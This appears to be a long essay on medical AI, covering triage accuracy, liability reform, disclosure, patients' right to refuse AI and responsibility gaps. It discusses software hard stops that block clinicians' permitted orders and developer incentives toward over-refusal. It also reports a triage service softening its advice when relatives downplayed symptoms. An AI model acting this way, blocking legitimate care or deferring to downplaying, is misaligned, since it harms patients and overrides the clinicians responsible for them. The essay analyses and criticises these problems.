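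Ashwin Ramaswamy and colleagues at Mount Sinai in New York tested ChatGPT Health, a consumer service from OpenAI, soon after its launch and published the results in *Nature Medicine* in 2026. Doctors wrote 60 cases across 21 areas of medicine, and the researchers ran 16 versions of each, for a total of 960 answers. The service rated 52% of the emergencies as less urgent than they were. It recognised classic emergencies such as stroke, but told some patients with ketoacidosis or failing breathing to see a doctor within a day or two. In borderline cases, its advice tended to become less urgent when the patient mentioned that a friend or relative had played down the symptoms.

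The 52% and the nurses' one-third are not directly comparable, because the nurses saw real patients and the researchers defined an emergency differently. Sixteen versions of one case also provide less evidence than sixteen patients would. A later version of the service may do better. Still, a patient who follows such advice at home has no waiting-room nurse to notice that she is breathing fast.

Accurate software doesn't guarantee accurate triage either. Andrew Bean of Oxford University and colleagues, also in *Nature Medicine* in 2026, gave 1,298 British adults medical scenarios and asked what they would do. Language models working alone identified the right level of care 56.3% of the time on average. People using the same models did so less than 44.2% of the time, no better than people who used whatever sources they normally would. The models dated from 2024, and newer ones have more medical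 knowledge, but participants often left out details the model needed. A better model can't fix that unless it prompts users for those details.

In July 2026 the National Union of Healthcare Workers complained to state and federal authorities about how Kaiser screens patients seeking mental health care. The union alleges that an algorithm assesses them and recommends a level of care without supervision by a licensed clinician, according to World Journal's *加州新法 禁AI獨立執行醫療任務 須確保由專業人員判斷決策*. A Kaiser spokeswoman did not answer the newspaper's questions about the complaint or the technology behind the tool. She wrote that clinicians, not AI or other tools, make care decisions at Kaiser.

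Both accounts could be accurate. If the tool recommends a routine appointment and a therapist makes every decision at that appointment, a clinician has decided the care but may not have decided how long the patient waited for it. It would help to know how often clinicians changed the recommended level and how long after the screening they first looked at it. Kaiser and the union both have an interest in the answer, the union because it represents therapists whose work such a tool could replace.

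The hospital is the most likely defendant when triage goes wrong. In *Darnley v Croydon* (2018), a receptionist at a London hospital told a man with a head injury that he would wait four or five hours, when a nurse would have seen him within about half an hour. He left after 19 minutes and suffered permanent brain damage. The UK Supreme Court held the hospital liable for the misleading information, even though the receptionist had no medical training. A court could easily reason the same way about a screen that shows the wrong waiting time.

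American patients have a narrower route under EMTALA, a 1986 federal law that requires emergency departments to give everyone who arrives an appropriate screening examination and lets patients sue hospitals that fail to do so. But most federal courts ask only whether the hospital screened the patient as it screens others with the same symptoms. A hospital whose software underrates chest pain equally in all patients might pass that test, so the patient would have to bring an ordinary negligence claim.

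### Who should pay?

The simplest reform would make every developer of an autonomous system accept liability for its errors, as Digital Diagnostics volunteered to do. A developer can correct a fault for all patients at once and can include the cost of injuries in its price. This works best for a narrow device whose maker controls nearly everything, and less well for triage, where the hospital may choose the threshold and decide how many nurses are on duty.

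Developer liability could also make systems too cautious. A company that pays damages when its system wrongly renews a drug, but not when it wrongly refuses, will refuse too often. Doctronic charges $39 for an ordinary video visit and $4 for a renewal, so it would also earn more by referring patients than by renewing their prescriptions if it charged its usual price for referrals. To offset these incentives, the developer would also have to be liable for harmful delays, but patients find those injuries the hardest to prove.

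Shared liability divides responsibility for damages according to what each party controlled. Tanner (2026), in *The liability battle over medical AI is coming*, reports that Utah is considering this approach. Brian Anderson, who heads the Coalition for Health AI, told her that Doctronic's malpractice policy might be a sign that technology companies are starting to accept a share of liability. The AMA also wants each party to be accountable for what it controls. Hospitals and AI companies would both find that principle easy to support in general but harder to support once they had to apply it.

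AI agents are systems that carry out a series of tasks by themselves. Anderson described "a standoff" between health systems and the leading AI laboratories over who will control these agents and be responsible for them. He said the health system is liable today in most states. Hospitals fear that an agent could act outside their protected systems and expose patients' records. Their clinicians also may not know why an agent did something.

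The hospital and the AI laboratory each control part of what an agent does. The hospital decides whether the agent may only read a chart or may also cancel a scan, and the laboratory can't see the hospital's appointment book. But the laboratory built the model and may update it, so an agent that behaved well in the hospital's tests in May could behave differently in June. A sensible contract would make the hospital responsible for the permissions it granted and the laboratory responsible for what the model did within them. It should also require the laboratory to tell the hospital about every update so that the hospital can retest the agent.

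A patient may still not collect all her damages when liability is shared. Suppose a court awards her $1 million and assigns 60% of the fault to a bankrupt start-up and 40% to the hospital. In a state where each defendant pays only its own share, she gets $400,000. In a state where each defendant is liable for the whole sum, she gets the full $1 million from the hospital, which therefore has a strong reason to check a start-up's finances before buying from it.

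Compulsory insurance would pay injured patients even if the liable company went bankrupt. It would also give insurers a reason to inspect the software. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* notes that insurers often act as private regulators. But as that title indicates, insurers are retreating from AI, and if they won't cover a system, compulsory insurance bans it, even if it is safer than the care patients get now. Some malpractice insurers have begun to offer special AI coverage, according to Medical Economics' *AI on Trial* (2025), but with so few claims to learn from, they are largely guessing at the price.

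Insurance still pays only after someone proves liability. A no-fault fund would drop that requirement, as New Zealand does for injuries caused by medical treatment, including a failure to treat. In return, patients there generally can't sue for compensation. The United States has a smaller version for vaccines, which it pays for with a tax of 75 cents per dose for each disease the vaccine prevents. With invented numbers, a fund for AI renewals might look like this:

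- Serious injuries: 1 in 100,000 renewals
- Average compensation: $200,000
- Levy per renewal: $200,000 / 100,000 = $2

That is half of what Doctronic charges. If the true figure is close to that, the current price is low partly because injured patients bear some of the cost.

A flat levy charges careful and careless companies the same, so the fund would have to raise the rate for systems that cause more injuries. It would also have to decide which injuries the software caused. The woman with meningitis would no longer need to prove that anyone was negligent, but at 37.5% she would still get nothing from a fund that required more than 50%. A fund could pay for lost chances instead, but would then have many more claimants.

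The fourth proposal is to license the software as a practitioner. The Cicero Institute, a conservative think tank, has written a model bill to license AI systems that fully or partly replace clinicians, and its lobbyists have argued for it in Iowa and Idaho, according to AFT's *Healthcare workers warn*. Eric Bressman of the University of Pennsylvania favours licensing because he thinks AI that does a clinician's work should have to meet a common standard before it treats anyone, as doctors must. California has taken the opposite approach with AB 1979, which from January 2027 bars hospitals and clinics from letting AI perform licensed tasks independently.

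Licensing could close the gap that let HeartWise escape malpractice law in *Sampson*, because a licensed system, or the company behind it, might count as a health care provider. But many states limit the damages that patients can recover from health care providers, so licensing could also limit the company's liability.

The main objection is that a licence disciplines people by threatening their livelihood and reputation. Public Citizen, a consumer group, objects that no AI system takes on professional ethical duties, while the clinicians around it remain liable. Michael Massey, a resident physician in Maryland, told AFT, a union that represents health workers, that he saw no accountability in the Cicero bill. Legislators could address some of these concerns by putting the duties on the company and requiring it to hold insurance.

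Updates are harder to deal with, because a company can replace the model under its licence overnight, while a doctor changes little in the week after she passes her examinations. Mello has warned of "scope creep", in which a vendor makes significant changes to an accepted tool without the scrutiny it faced at first. A licensing board would need to test each substantial update and plan for the day it suspends a licence. One suspended doctor's patients can go to her colleagues, but suspending a system that renewed prescriptions for half a million people would mean finding doctors for all of them before their pills ran out.

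## Can a patient refuse the machine or overrule its caution?

A patient who renews a prescription through Utah's chatbot knows she is dealing with software, but many other patients don't know whether AI is used in their care. Pew Research Center's *Americans want transparency when AI is used in their healthcare* (2026) reports that only 16% of American adults said a provider had ever used AI in their care, and 46% weren't sure. A patient can't refuse a tool she doesn't know about, so any right to refuse depends first on what her doctor is required to tell her.

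### Two tests for what a doctor must disclose

*Informed Consent and Medical Artificial Intelligence* (Cohen, 2020) reports that American states divide roughly evenly between two tests for what a doctor must tell a patient. The Kansas Supreme Court set out the older test in *Natanson v. Kline* (1960), holding that a doctor must tell a patient what a reasonable doctor would tell her in the same circumstances. The other test comes from *Canterbury v. Spence* (1972), in which a young man had back surgery without being told that it could paralyse him. A federal appeals court held that a doctor must disclose any risk that a reasonable person in the patient's position would probably consider significant in deciding whether to go ahead.

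The UK Supreme Court adopted a patient-based test for disclosing risk in *Montgomery v Lanarkshire* (2015). Nadine Montgomery, who was small and had diabetes, faced a 9–10% risk that her baby's shoulders would get stuck during birth. Her obstetrician didn't mention it because she believed most women would ask for a caesarean if told. The shoulders did get stuck, and the baby was born with severe disabilities. The court held that a doctor must disclose the risks a reasonable person in the patient's position would find significant, plus any that the doctor knows, or should know, would matter to this particular patient. A violinist, for example, would care about a slight risk of a numb finger that most people might ignore.

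In the United States, a patient whose doctor breaks these rules can win compensation only if she also shows that the undisclosed risk came about and that she, or a prudent person in her position, would have decided differently if she had known. Suppose a patient proves that her doctor should have told her that software would read her scan. She would almost certainly have had the scan anyway, so she would get no compensation. Some states also require disclosure only for surgery and other invasive procedures.

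Most of these cases concern treatment that a doctor gave, whereas a hard stop withholds it. The closest precedent for withheld care may be *Truman v. Thomas* (1980), in which a woman died of cervical cancer after declining smear tests. California's Supreme Court held that her doctor had a duty to explain the danger of going without one. By the same reasoning, a doctor whose order is blocked should explain the danger of waiting. In the meningitis case, the doctor should have told whoever came with the patient that software was blocking the antibiotic, that delay was dangerous and that other drugs were available. A relative might have replied that the patient had taken a related antibiotic last year without a reaction. That conversation could have helped far more than a notice in the lobby that the hospital uses AI.

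### Does it matter to the patient that her doctor used AI?

Glenn Cohen concludes that American doctors usually don't break informed consent law by not telling patients they used AI. A doctor choosing a treatment may draw on half-remembered lectures, journal articles and her last 30 patients, and nobody expects her to list them. If AI is one more input, she doesn't have to mention it either.

He considers the objection that a patient would certainly want to know if her doctor had consulted a Magic 8-Ball, a toy that gives random answers, and that an opaque model is similar. He replies that the model is more like aspirin, which doctors have good reason to trust even if they can't explain how it works. But if neither a regulator nor the hospital has tested the model, the comparison with the toy has some merit.

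Cohen also identifies situations in which a patient would have a better claim:

- She asks whether the doctor relied on AI, and the doctor falsely says no.
- The doctor adopts the software's recommendation automatically, so that the software in effect replaces her. In *Perna v. Pirozzi* (1983), New Jersey's highest court let a man sue after two other surgeons performed an operation for which he said he had chosen a particular one.
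- The hospital uses the software to save money rather than to improve care, which resembles an undisclosed financial conflict of interest.

He isn't sure courts would accept even these. The second fits a mandatory protocol fairly well, since the patient believes her doctor or nurse is deciding.

Michelle Mello and her Stanford colleagues Char and Xu give more weight to patients' views. Their 2025 *JAMA* article, quoted in Stanford Health Policy's *Ethical Obligations to Inform Patients About Use of AI Tools* (2025), cites surveys in which 60% of American adults said they would be uncomfortable with their physician relying on AI, and 63% said it was very true that they would want to know about its use. But they don't want doctors to disclose every tool, which could overwhelm patients and erode trust, according to the Greenwall Foundation's *Navigating AI in Health Care*. In *Liability and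 Risk Management for Using AI Tools*, her slides for a talk to nurses, Mello says that whether to disclose a tool depends on how great the risk of physical harm is and whether the patient has a meaningful opportunity to do anything about it.

Whether to tell a patient about an AI tool reasonably depends on how much the tool affects her safety and what she can do with the information. An AI note-taker poses little physical risk, but she can easily ask the doctor to switch it off, so it makes sense to ask her first. A sepsis alert matters much more to her safety, but a feverish patient can do little with the knowledge that one is running. A hard stop that blocks a drug she needs raises both concerns, because the delay may injure her and she may be able to supply the missing information or ask for a different drug.

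More recent surveys confirm that people want to know when AI is used in their care. Pew Research Center found that 81% wanted their provider to tell them if AI helped make a diagnosis, 72% if it took notes and 56% if it scheduled an appointment. Verasight's *Many Americans want permission before AI is used in their healthcare* reports that when a 2025 survey asked about clinical uses such as diagnosis, 54% wanted to give permission each time and 32% wanted only notice.

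People may care more about being told that AI is used in their care than about being able to refuse it. Stein, Udaiyar and colleagues (2026), in *Patient expectations for artificial intelligance transparency and agency*, surveyed patient and family advisers at nine hospitals. On a five-point scale, the advisers rated the statement that all patients should be informed at 4.48, but the statement that patients should be able to opt out at only 3.33. Only about 20 advisers took part, nearly all white and most with degrees, so their answers don't outweigh a national survey. In a much larger survey by West Health and Gallup, 56% of patients were comfortable with AI making diagnosis or treatment decisions that their doctor could override, and 9% were comfortable with AI making them without review (Thompson (2026), in *Patients More Comfortable Than Doctors With AI-Driven Healthcare Decisions, Survey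 Finds*).

The philosopher Joshua Hatherley doubts that such figures can create a duty to disclose. In *Are clinicians ethically obligated to disclose their use of medical machine learning* (2024), he points out that many patients in a homophobic society might refuse care from a gay doctor, but this wouldn't oblige doctors to disclose their sexuality. He thinks a reasonable patient wouldn't reject a doctor for using a tool that improves her judgment. He also sees a double standard in requiring doctors to disclose an algorithm's possible biases but not their own.

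Hatherley is right that a survey can't settle what a reasonable patient would want. But some patients have good reasons to want the information, such as a woman whose ethnic group was poorly represented in the tool's training data. Surveys also provide some evidence of whether a reasonable patient would find the information significant, which is the test for disclosure under *Canterbury*. They provide much less evidence that a patient would have refused the treatment, which she must also show to collect damages.

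His warning that hospitals could misuse disclosure is more persuasive. A hospital shouldn't use an unreliable tool, and a patient's signature doesn't make the tool reliable. But the hospital could point to the signed form and argue that the patient had accepted the risk. Kayte Spector-Bagdady and Alex John London make a similar argument in an editorial that the Greenwall Foundation summarises. They want hospitals to establish that a tool is safe, effective and fair before anyone discusses which uses need consent.

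### Disclosure laws and California's vetoed consent rule

Some states have passed laws on disclosing AI use before courts have settled the question. California requires health facilities and doctors' offices to put a disclaimer on messages about a patient's clinical information that generative AI has written, unless a licensed clinician has read and reviewed them. These messages must also explain how to reach a human. A broader Texas rule, in force since January 2026, requires providers to tell patients when they use AI in their care. In an emergency, they may do so afterwards, as soon as reasonably possible. Utah lets companies offer mental health chatbots that disclose they are AI, according to the National Law Review.

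The European Union has required since 2 August 2026 that people be told when they are dealing directly with an AI system, and Italy requires disclosure whenever AI is used in a patient's care (*Artificial Intelligence in Gynecology and Obstetrics*). Neither rule gives the patient a right to refuse its use. *A health-conformant reading of the GDPR’s right* found no explicit right in European patients' rights law to refuse automated medical decisions. The EU's data protection law restricts decisions based solely on automated processing, but generally not those where a doctor makes a real decision with the software's help.

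California's SB 903 would have required consent, but only in psychotherapy. Before using AI to record or transcribe a session, a therapist would have had to tell the patient about it and its specific purpose and get her clear agreement. Accepting general terms of use or closing a pop-up wouldn't have counted. She could have withdrawn her agreement later, and she would have kept her right to care if she refused, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 903* (2026). Holland & Knight's *Keeping Humans In The Loop* (2026) describes the final version as also requiring consent before AI screened a patient for care.

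The bill passed its final votes by 40 to 0 in the Senate and 74 to 1 in the Assembly (LegiScan's *CA SB903* (2026)). Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 30 September 2026. He thought its definitions were broad enough to harm legitimate clinical tools, and he objected to requiring a professional to approve routine screening results. California's medical and hospital associations had raised a similar concern about tools that direct patients to the right care.

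Those objections concern the bill's scope and its approval rule, and largely do not apply to the consent rule for recordings. Senator Steve Padilla, the bill's author, has said he will reintroduce it in the session that opens on 7 December, and the consent rule is worth keeping if he does. A patient may tell a therapist things she has told nobody else, and the therapist can take notes by hand if she refuses to be recorded.

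### A right to refuse AI

Refusing a diagnostic tool is harder to accommodate. In 2020, the philosophers Thomas Ploug and Søren Holm argued that patients should be able to withdraw from AI diagnosis and treatment planning. Their reasons were that doctors help patients work out what they value and act on it, that AI systems can be biased and opaque, and that patients may rationally fear AI's effects on society, such as a few companies monopolising diagnosis.

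Hatherley distinguishes a weak right, to refuse diagnosis performed entirely by AI, from a strong right, to refuse any AI involvement. He attacks the strong version and the argument that patients' rational fears about AI justify a right to refuse it. Patients have had rational fears about managed care (insurers' control over treatment to limit costs) for decades, and nobody thinks this entitles them to opt out of it. *Should we have a right to refuse diagnostics and treatment planning* (2020) supports the right but drops the argument from rational fears, because somebody would have to judge whether each patient's ideology or religion was rational. It relies instead on individual autonomy and social pluralism. This is a better foundation, since a patient who refuses surgery doesn't have to give a good reason either.

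The same paper would limit the right to refuse AI where refusal would cause unnecessary harm or futile treatment, cost too much or deprive other patients of adequate care. The cost depends mostly on how easily staff can separate the AI from the rest of the patient's care. If a radiologist reads the scan herself and AI offers a second opinion, she can leave it unopened. If AI is part of how the scanner produces the image, the hospital would have to keep another scanner that works without it. If that scanner cost $1 million a year and 200 patients used it annually, each refusal would cost $5,000 that the hospital could have spent on other patients.

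*Patient Refusal of LLM-Assisted Care* similarly distinguishes avoidable uses of AI from AI embedded in infrastructure. It finds the case for refusal strongest where AI threatens privacy, meaningful human oversight or fair treatment, and weakest where refusal would require the hospital to run parallel systems.

The objection that refusing AI could mean worse care is weaker than the objection about cost. A competent adult may refuse a blood transfusion that would save her life, so she can surely accept a slightly less accurate reading of her scan. Her doctor should tell her roughly how much accuracy she is giving up, for the reason the court gave in *Truman*. The harder problem is that there may be no human available to read the scan instead. A respondent to the survey in *Developing professional ethical guidance for healthcare AI use (PEG-AI)* asked what would happen if AI reporting of scans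 became normal and humans lost the skill or weren't available. A patient who refused AI would then have to go without a scan.

*The right to a second opinion on Artificial Intelligence diagnosis* (Ploug and Holm, 2022) proposes that patients have a right to a second opinion, though not necessarily from a physician. Hospitals could provide this more cheaply. If the second opinion came from another AI system, its value would depend on whether the two systems made different mistakes. Suppose each misses 10% of tumours. If their errors are independent, both will miss only 1%. If they were trained on the same scans and miss mostly the same tumours, both will miss nearly 10%, and the second opinion will make the patient more confident while catching few additional tumours.

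### The values built into a threshold

Some patients accept AI but disagree with what it is designed to achieve. The bioethicist Rosalind McDougall argued in 2019 that systems that rank treatments should allow for patients' different values. Her main example was IBM's Watson for Oncology, which ranked treatments likely to extend life above those that would preserve its quality. A patient who prefers eight good months to twelve bad ones would want a different ranking.

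In 2022 Jonathan Birch and colleagues extended the argument to thresholds. A model may calculate that a patient has a 7% chance of cancer, but somebody has to decide whether 7% is enough to recommend a biopsy. That depends on how bad it is to miss a cancer compared with having an unnecessary biopsy, and patients differ about this. A developer who sets one threshold for everyone makes that comparison before the patient has said anything.

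Hatherley replies that textbooks contain values too, and that doctors have their own thresholds for making a diagnosis. As long as the software only assists, the doctor and patient can discuss the options and reach a different decision. He is probably right about advisory systems, provided the doctor knows which values the developer chose. But his reply doesn't cover a hard stop, which, unlike a textbook, can prevent a nurse from giving more than the recommended dose.

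### A dying patient and a held dose

In another invented case, a 71-year-old man is in hospital dying of pancreatic cancer, with perhaps a week to live. It is two in the morning, and his morphine no longer controls the pain. His physician explains that a higher dose should relieve it but might slow his breathing dangerously, and he asks for the higher dose. The hospital's software estimates a 4% chance of serious breathing trouble. Because it holds every order with a risk above 2%, he must wait for a pharmacist to review the order.

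The 2% threshold implies a judgment about how much pain relief is worth. If serious breathing trouble is *k* times as bad as a night of pain, a dose that reliably relieves the pain for a night is worth giving when the risk of such trouble is below 1/*k*. A 2% threshold therefore fits a patient for whom serious breathing trouble is 50 times as bad as a night of pain.

| | Harm compared with a night of pain | Highest acceptable risk | At a 4% risk |
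| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hospital's setting | 50 times as bad | 2% | Hold |
| Man of 40 after knee surgery | 200 times as bad | 0.5% | Hold |
| Dying man | 10 times as bad | 10% | Give |

Even if the software predicts both patients' risks perfectly, the hospital's limit on risk is too strict for the dying man, who has a week to lose, and too lax for the knee patient, who has decades to lose.

The patient's consent settles whether this much relief is worth the risk, since no one is better placed to compare the two. His consent also protects the physician from a claim that she hid the danger, and it removes the main reason for stopping the order on his behalf.

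The patient's consent doesn't settle whether the order is correct. If the physician meant 10 milligrams of morphine and typed 100, the patient has not agreed to the dose on the screen. He accepted a risk of about 4%, so a new blood test showing that his kidneys are failing and that morphine is building up in his body would require another conversation. He also can't confirm that the predicted risk is accurate. It may be too high, because people who have taken morphine for weeks tolerate doses that would endanger someone new to it, and a model trained mainly on surgical patients may not account for that.

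The law generally supports the physician if her aim is to relieve pain and the dose is appropriate. In the English case *R v Adams* (1957), the judge told the jury that a doctor may do what is proper and necessary to relieve suffering even if it incidentally shortens life. The US Supreme Court recognised a similar distinction in *Vacco v. Quill* (1997), which upheld New York's ban on assisted suicide. The conflict may be rare in practice. Nigel Sykes and Andrew Thorns reviewed the research in 2003 and found no good evidence that opioids shorten life when doctors use them properly to treat symptoms at the end of life.

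Leaving a dying patient in pain can also lead to liability. In 2001 a California jury awarded $1.5 million to the family of William Bergman, an 85-year-old with lung cancer whose doctor had undertreated his pain, though the judge reduced the award to $250,000. The family sued under the state's elder abuse law, which required them to prove more than ordinary negligence. A physician who orders enough morphine and spends the night trying to get it released has a good defence to such a claim, but a hospital that knows its software holds these orders at night and has done nothing about it has a weaker one.

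The software could instead take the patient's preference as an input. After talking to him, the physician would record that comfort is the goal of his care and that he accepts a risk of up to 10%. The system would still predict a 4% risk but would compare it with a limit of 10% instead of 2%. Similarly, insulin pumps already let their wearers choose a higher glucose target for exercise. A separate check would still flag implausible doses, because those could be typing errors rather than the patient's choice.

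This design could go wrong if busy staff ticked the comfort box for every elderly patient or used it to bypass the pharmacist. The record should therefore say who spoke to the patient and when, and it should lapse if the patient's condition changes or he changes his mind. A hospital could check the records by asking a sample of patients whether the conversation took place.

### Opioid risk scores

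Software already scores patients with chronic pain without their agreement. American states keep databases of prescriptions for controlled drugs, and many use Bamboo Health's NarxCare program to analyse them. It gives each patient scores of up to 999 for her use of opioids and other controlled drugs and for her risk of overdose. The scores rise with factors such as the number of doctors who have prescribed for her. They are officially advisory, and the company says they shouldn't replace a doctor's judgment.

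In 2021 Maia Szalavitz reported in *Wired* on a Michigan woman with endometriosis, a painful condition. A hospital stopped her opioids and sent her home, and her gynaecologist then stopped treating her, citing a NarxCare report. She eventually traced the problem to drugs that vets had prescribed for her dogs, which the database listed under her name. Her case shows the practical value of disclosure, because only she knew about the dogs and she could have quickly explained the prescriptions if a doctor had shown her the record before acting on it.

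Szalavitz also cited research suggesting that about 20% of the patients most likely to be flagged as "doctor shoppers" had cancer. Cancer patients often see several specialists, so a count of prescribers can make a very ill person look like a drug seeker. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention excludes cancer pain, palliative care and end-of-life care from its opioid prescribing guideline, so software that applies the guideline's dose limits to a dying man is using them on a patient the guideline does not cover.

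Cutting opioids also carries risks, so a hospital can't assume that withholding them is the safe choice. In a 2021 paper, Alicia Agnoli and colleagues studied 113,618 American patients on stable, higher doses. Those whose doctors reduced their doses had 9.3 overdoses or withdrawal crises per 100 person-years, compared with 5.5 among the others. Some of the patients whose doses were reduced may have been in trouble already, which would explain part of the gap.

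The best evidence for opioid scores comes from a system that used them to prompt a review of the patient's care. The Department of Veterans Affairs ranks its patients on opioids by their predicted risk, and in a randomised trial across 140 of its facilities it varied how many of the highest-ranked patients staff had to review. Kiersten Strombotne and colleagues reported in 2022 that patients who had to be reviewed were 22% less likely to die over the next four months. It isn't clear which part of the review helped, but the score led a team to look at the patient's whole situation, whereas the Michigan woman's doctors stopped treating her.

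### Refusing treatment is different from demanding it

A patient's consent permits treatment but doesn't oblige anyone to provide it. In *Burke* (2005), England's Court of Appeal held that a patient can't require a doctor to give treatment that the doctor considers clinically inappropriate. In *United States v. Rutherford* (1979), the US Supreme Court refused to exempt terminally ill patients seeking Laetrile, an unproven cancer remedy, from federal drug laws. If the dying man's physician thought the higher dose was wrong for him, the man's willingness to take the risk wouldn't oblige the physician to give it.

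But his physician agrees with him, so the rule in *Burke* doesn't help the hospital much. The court was protecting a doctor's judgment about a particular patient, and here the software is blocking that judgment. The pharmacist may still have a professional objection to this man's dose, and if so he should explain it, but a threshold that a committee set last spring for every patient in the hospital doesn't count as one.

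A patient's right to refuse AI is limited. Patients can refuse treatment for any reason, including distrust of AI, but clinicians decide how to process samples and which tests to offer, according to *Ethical and legal considerations influencing human involvement*. It is therefore unclear whether a patient in England could consent to a biopsy but forbid the laboratory to analyse it with AI. She could refuse the biopsy altogether, but then she would go without the test.

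In an emergency, a doctor may treat a patient without consent if she can't decide and delay is dangerous, unless the doctor knows of a valid refusal. In *Malette v. Shulman* (1990), an Ontario court held a doctor liable for giving blood to an unconscious Jehovah's Witness who carried a card refusing it. A card refusing AI would be much harder to honour than one refusing blood, because if staff took the patient out of the software that orders the emergency queue, they would need another way to decide how long she should wait.

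The woman with meningitis was confused when she arrived, so nobody could rely on her consent or expect her to correct the allergy record. A relative could have supplied the history. The emergency rule allowed her physician to give the antibiotic without anyone's consent, but it did not remove the system's block on the drug.

The dying man will probably lose the ability to decide before he dies. If he has recorded his preference, it should still apply to the situation it describes. If he hasn't, an American surrogate would normally try to decide as he would have, while doctors in England would act in his best interests, taking account of his known wishes. In each case, somebody still has to examine him. If he is hard to wake, he may be close to death from the cancer or have had too much morphine, and the nurse can't tell which from his acceptance of a 10% risk.

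## Is anyone to blame when nobody controlled the outcome?

If the dying man stops breathing in the night, his nurse may never learn whether the cancer or the morphine killed him. A court can decide who pays his family without deciding whether she deserves blame. Philosophers usually set two conditions for blame, which *Artificial intelligence in health care* traces back to Aristotle. A person must have had control over what she did, unless she lost it through her own recklessness, as a surgeon does when he operates drunk. She must also have understood what she was doing and what would probably follow, unless her ignorance came from negligence, as when a nurse doesn't know about an allergy because she never opened the chart.

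Both conditions come in degrees, as another invented case shows. A 70-year-old man is on a ward with a chest infection. At three in the morning a machine-learning model flags him for sepsis. The hospital's protocol requires the nurse to start two litres of fluid within half an hour unless a doctor cancels it. The alert shows a score but no reasons. She has noticed that his ankles are swollen and that he can't lie flat, which suggests a weak heart that might not cope with the fluid. She calls the doctor, who is busy with a cardiac arrest. Last month the hospital disciplined a colleague for ignoring an alert. She starts the fluid, and the man, who never had sepsis, dies when his lungs fill.

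Nobody forced her to give the fluid, so she had some control. Aristotle discussed a captain who chooses to throw his cargo overboard in a storm, though he wouldn't in calm weather. We excuse the captain because the ship was worth more than the cargo. A nurse's job isn't worth more than a patient's life, so if she had been sure the fluid would kill him, fear of discipline would be a poor excuse. But she only suspected it. For all she knew, the model had detected a pattern in his blood tests that she had missed, and withholding fluid from a patient with sepsis can also kill.

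### Matthias's responsibility gap

In *The responsibility gap* (2004), Andreas Matthias argued that learning machines can leave both conditions unmet for everyone involved. With an ordinary machine, he wrote, the maker hands control to the operator through the manual, which specifies what the machine will do. When someone is hurt, the operator is responsible if the machine did what the manual specified, and the maker is responsible if it did not. A machine that changes its own behaviour has no manual that specifies what it will do.

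| Matthias's premise | In the nurse's case |
| --- | --- |
| People are responsible only for what they can control and know enough about | The nurse had a little of each |
| Programmers who train a network, instead of writing its rules, can't check what it has learned | Nobody wrote a rule that flagged this man |
| The machine's surroundings increasingly shape its behaviour | The model learned from patients' records |
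| Useful machines must keep learning while they work, so they will make mistakes while they work | False if the developer froze the model before release |
| People often can't supervise the machine, because it has more information or works too fast, or because supervision costs too much | She saw a score, and the doctor was elsewhere |
| Society can't do without such machines | Hospitals want early warning of sepsis |

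Matthias concluded that society must either give up such machines, which he thought unrealistic, or face a responsibility gap, because it would be unjust to blame people for things they couldn't control. He wanted moral practice and the law to address that gap. One of his examples was a program that looks for lung cancer in biopsies where no senior pathologist is available. Its designers accepted more false alarms to make missed cancers very unlikely, so some healthy people would get a frightening diagnosis. Matthias thought it unfair to blame the programmer, who had done the best he could. He also rejected having an expert confirm each result, because if an expert were available, nobody would need the program.

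The fourth premise does not fit most hospitals, where developers typically train a model, freeze it and later replace it with a new version. This weakens the argument but does not defeat it, because a frozen network is still opaque. *Responsibility Gaps and Black Box Healthcare AI* (Lang, Nyholm and Blumenthal-Barby, 2023) bases its own case on that opacity.

A bigger difficulty is that the model's false alarm killed the man only because the protocol called for two litres of fluid in response. People wrote that protocol in plain English, and any of them could have added an exception for a weak heart. Matthias's argument may cover the false alarm, but it doesn't cover the fluid. Nor does it cover the meningitis case, because somebody chose how much weight to give a childhood rash.

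### The moral crumple zone

Matthias worried that there would be no one to blame, but the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish thinks people tend to blame the wrong person. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), she compares the nearest human operator to the part of a car that crumples in a crash. That part protects the driver, while the operator of an automated system protects the technology's reputation by taking the blame.

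Her main examples come from outside medicine. In 2009 ice blocked the airspeed sensors of an Air France jet over the Atlantic, and the autopilot handed control to pilots who had spent most of their careers monitoring it. One of them wrongly pulled the nose up. The wings soon met the oncoming air at such an extreme angle that the computer rejected the reading and the stall warning stopped. Whenever a pilot correctly lowered the nose, the warning started again. All 228 people on board died. Airbus already knew these sensors could ice up and had begun replacing them, but not yet on this plane. American headlines focused on the pilots.

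Elish objects that responsibility stayed with the pilots even though engineers, managers and regulators shared control of the flight. She doesn't claim that the pilots flew well. American rules still make the pilot "directly responsible for, and ... the final authority as to," the aircraft's operation. Similarly, *Ethics of AI in Medicine* holds that the treating clinician generally bears final responsibility, unless the technology has a fault she couldn't have foreseen or discovered.

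Some accidents do not make the operator a crumple zone. In the 1980s, a radiation machine called the Therac-25 gave massive overdoses in six known accidents, while its screen indicated that the dose had not gone through. Press coverage and lawsuits focused on the machine and its manufacturer. Elish points out that the technician had no way of knowing about the overdose, and that the facts emerged slowly. The operators who get blamed are those who seem, in hindsight, to have had a chance to step in. The nurse fits that description well, because the record shows she suspected a weak heart and gave the fluid anyway.

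The idea is easy to overuse. Elish also discusses the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. Its software had failed to recognise the pedestrian, and Uber had disabled the car's own emergency braking. Prosecutors charged only the safety driver, who later pleaded guilty to endangerment. But police found that the driver had been streaming a television show. RaDonda Vaught, the Tennessee nurse who gave the wrong drug, also missed a warning printed on the vial. Both women deserved some blame, but it was unfair that so little fell on anyone else.

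### A "superhuman" burden on doctors

Christopher Myers of Johns Hopkins University and two colleagues made a parallel argument about doctors in *JAMA Health Forum* in 2025. According to Johns Hopkins Medicine's *Rx* (2025), they think AI puts "an immense, almost superhuman, burden on physicians". Hospitals expect doctors to use AI to avoid mistakes, and also to know when the AI is wrong. A doctor can go wrong by trusting bad advice or by rejecting good advice, and she often can't tell whether the advice is good.

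A small calculation shows why "superhuman" is close to literally true. Suppose a doctor and an AI tool each answer the same 100 yes-or-no questions about patients:

- Both right: 75
- Only the tool right: 15
- Only the doctor right: 5
- Both wrong: 5

The doctor alone gets 80 cases right, and if she always follows the tool she gets 90. Anyone who reviews her cases afterwards knows which advice was bad, and will expect her to have accepted the tool's answer in the 15 disagreements where it was right and rejected it in the 5 where it was wrong, which makes 95. She could reach 95 only if she knew beforehand which disagreements the tool had right.

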